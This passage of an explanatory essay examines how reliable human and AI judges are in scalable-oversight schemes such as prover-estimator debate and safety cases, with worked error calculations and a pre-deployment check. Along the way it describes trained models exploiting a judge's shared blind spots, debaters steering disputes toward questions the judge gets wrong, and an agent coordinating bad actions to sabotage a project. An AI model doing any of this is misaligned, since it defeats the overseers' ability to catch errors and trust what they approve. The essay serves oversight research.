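This method works only if the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities can't change its conclusion much. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a chance of at most ρε of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do, ρ is 4. For a proof with 20 steps, ρ is 20, because an error in any step breaks the proof. The prover loses if a true answer has no stable argument, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. A July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability used in the first version of the main theorem.

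The theory makes no similar allowance for errors by the judge. It treats human judgment as an oracle, a function that always returns the right answer. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest prover can recover its earlier losses. In a debate three levels deep with a ρ of 4, the final round, which the human judge decides, carries 256 times the weight of the opening answer. A systematic error by the judge on the last small question can therefore outweigh all the earlier rounds.

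Newer theoretical work on debate still models human judgment as an oracle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats it as a function that answers yes or no. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) lets the answers vary at random but still relies on them to settle disputed claims. The *Cognitive Science* agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute lists a trial of prover-estimator debate with human participants among its open problems.

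*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show about the judge. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, here an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. One of the case's assumptions is "good human input". Because a model simulates the human judge, this means that people's systematic errors about the truth must stay within a limit, and so must the simulated judge's systematic errors about what people would say. Tests on essays and debate speeches mostly cover the second requirement, since they measure agreement with people. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they don't know how much systematic error would be acceptable.

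Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, give reasons to doubt the first part. Besides bias, they list disputed values, limited attention, weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and the difficulty of verifying work that requires expertise. Their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, adds that familiar biases, such as anchoring on a number, distort the human feedback that companies use in training. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a direct test of human judges that adds rhetorical tricks to one side of a debate with a known answer and measures whether that side gains an advantage.

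### Why averaging removes only some errors

Buhl and colleagues focus on systematic errors because they expect random ones to average out during training. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time. If each verdict independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of 25 verdicts on a question will be right 98% of the time. But if the judge is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the others, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, however many verdicts it gives. A benchmark that records one verdict per question would show the same accuracy in both cases.

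The same applies to scores. If b is the error that all judgments of a text share and s is the typical random error, the average of n judgments has a typical error of

√(b² + s²/n)

With b = 0.5 and s = 1, the error is 1.12 points for one judgment and 0.54 points for the average of 25, and it never falls below 0.5 however many judgments are averaged.

Combining different judges helps only if their errors differ, and the earlier results on panels suggest that their errors often don't. The juries in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* did not significantly outperform the best single judge. Errors can also lean in one direction. When the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026) made an error, 60% to 65% of the time they accepted a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one.

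Shared errors are also the ones that a model in training can learn to exploit, since random errors don't reliably reward any particular mistake.

Repeated debates also can't catch a flaw that the judge never recognizes. In Buhl and colleagues' plan, a research paper by the agent has to win several debates before anyone uses it. If the judge independently misses a false paper in one debate out of ten, it will miss the paper in all of three debates one time in a thousand. That calculation doesn't apply to a flaw the judge never recognizes, because the judge will miss it in every debate.

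*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol that tolerates some systematic errors. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, and lets the opponent of a claim overturn up to that share of the judge's answers. A claim wins only if its argument still holds whichever answers the opponent overturns within that limit.

A judge's error rate is hard to measure because it depends on which questions are counted. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but if trained debaters steer half of their disputes to those questions, it will be wrong about half the time. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε, the judge error rate the method has to allow for, without correct answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could help in some cases. Otherwise, developers could raise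 ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it a little. This gives roughly the largest ε at which the method is still useful, but the judge's actual error rate may be higher.

### A check before deployment

A developer can't rule out every systematic error but can look for errors in the work that the judge will actually assess. A reasonable check has four steps:

1. Experts rate a few hundred pieces of work from the target task without seeing the judge's scores. At least two experts rate some of the same pieces, to show how closely a perfect judge could be expected to agree with them.
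2. The developer compares the judge's scores with the ratings, and looks separately at bad work that the judge approved.
3. The model to be supervised produces new work, and the experts rate a random sample of it. They also rate pieces that the judge scored highest out of many attempts, since these are the most likely to exploit its weaknesses.
4. The developer repeats the comparison during training, and whenever the judge or the supervised model changes.

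Tests of a judge need repeating because a judge that can supervise today's model may not be able to supervise the next one. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games in which success rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger, even for debate, which did best. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the related criticism that AI developers tend to write safety cases after building a system, whereas established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life.

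Small samples can make the comparison look more informative than it is. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with expert ratings on 100 items. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 0.693 and its standard error is 0.102, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.494 to 0.892. Converted back, this is a correlation between 0.46 and 0.71.

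| Items rated | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 to 0.64 |

Under the simple model of best-of-16 selection described earlier, a judge whose correlation is at the bottom of the interval for 100 items would raise quality by 0.81 standard deviations, and one at the top would raise it by 1.26. Telling whether a judge has got worse is even harder. If the developer collects 100 new items after an update, the measured correlation has to fall from 0.6 to about 0.39 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

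Detecting rare errors requires still larger samples. If experts find no serious error in 100 verdicts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the judge, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Experts can find such cases with less work by reviewing high-scoring answers than by rating thousands of ordinary ones.

### When expert ratings are scarce or wrong

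The work that most needs oversight often lacks the ratings that this check requires. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a set of safety experiments implies about a new model. More ratings don't help if the experts share a mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that light was thought to travel through. A panel of them might have agreed closely about which arguments for it were good, and a judge that matched their ratings would have learned their error.

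When the target task has no known answers, judges can be tested on easier cases that do. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing human judgment with the truth in mathematics, but warn that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answer. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends. These problems look more like the target task, and testing older models makes more of them available. But because people have already solved them, they may be easier to judge than problems that remain open.

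Another approach is sandwiching, in which experts check how well non-experts supervise a model. Earlier successes may overstate how well this works. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments and found that people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve. Sandwiching also can't reveal errors that the experts themselves make.

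Planting errors lets experimenters test AI judges without a complete expert assessment, because they already know what is wrong. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested eight models as judges in court cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. Only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings adopted the error, although the models may have remembered the case instead of checking the record. Most rulings avoided the error without correcting the lawyer. The correction rate was 9% with a plain prompt and 25% when the prompt stated the judge's obligation.

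Tests with planted errors also have to allow for random changes of verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gives the calculation for a test that compares a judge's verdicts before and after someone breaks a response. If the judge overlooks a share b of flaws and changes its verdict by chance a share r of the time, its verdict stays the same in a share

b(1 − r) + (1 − b)r

of cases. Suppose the verdict stays the same for 14% of the broken responses, and 10% of verdicts change by chance. Then b is (0.14 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20), or 5%. Even with this correction, the test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A model trained to satisfy reviewers will tend to make the errors they don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggest having one team use a model to hide errors in a body of research while another team, with its own AI help, tries to find them.

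When experts rate arguments instead of conclusions, as in LMCA, somebody still has to combine the arguments. Suppose ten papers each give a good argument that a model is safe, but all rest on the same assumption about how models behave. If that assumption has a one-in-ten chance of being false, there is a one-in-ten chance that all ten fail together. A judge could rate every paper correctly and still be far too confident about the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem for existing debate protocols too.

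### Using imperfect judges now, or restricting them

The argument for using imperfect AI judges now is that better judges are seldom available. People can't read everything that models produce, and they also make systematic errors. Mistakes are also tolerable where each one does little harm and someone can correct it. Buhl and colleagues present a safety case for an agent that works in an offline datacentre, where developers reset it about every 12 hours and continue to train it throughout. They think early advanced systems could do useful safety research under such conditions.

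The argument for restricting AI judges is that some mistakes can't be corrected in time. Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields later work exposes earlier errors. But an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Anthropic uses this argument to explain why it tested automated alignment research on problems with objective benchmarks, where success doesn't depend on fallible human judgment.

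Even in a low-stakes setting, we need to know the error rate fairly precisely to justify using a judge. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions per run and would need five bad ones to sabotage a project. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad, five or more occur in about 5% of runs. At 3%, they occur in about 72%. Finding no bad actions in a sample of 100 isn't enough to distinguish between these rates. An agent that coordinated its bad actions would also be more dangerous than this calculation suggests.

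Developers have good reason to use model judges to rank drafts, point out possible problems and choose what people should read, because a person can still catch the judge's mistakes. They have much less reason to release a system based only on a judge's approval.

For some work, the structure of the task can provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on the judge's past accuracy. In the main example in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer checks requirements drawn at random. If the schedule has a conflict, each draw has a known chance of finding it, whatever the model says. In general, if a correctly performed check lets a false claim pass with probability at most q, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least c, the false claim passes with probability at most

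1 − c(1 − q)

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, this is 0.55, so requiring six passes in a row keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below 3%. A schedule can be divided into requirements like this, but the claim that a research plan is worth pursuing usually can't.
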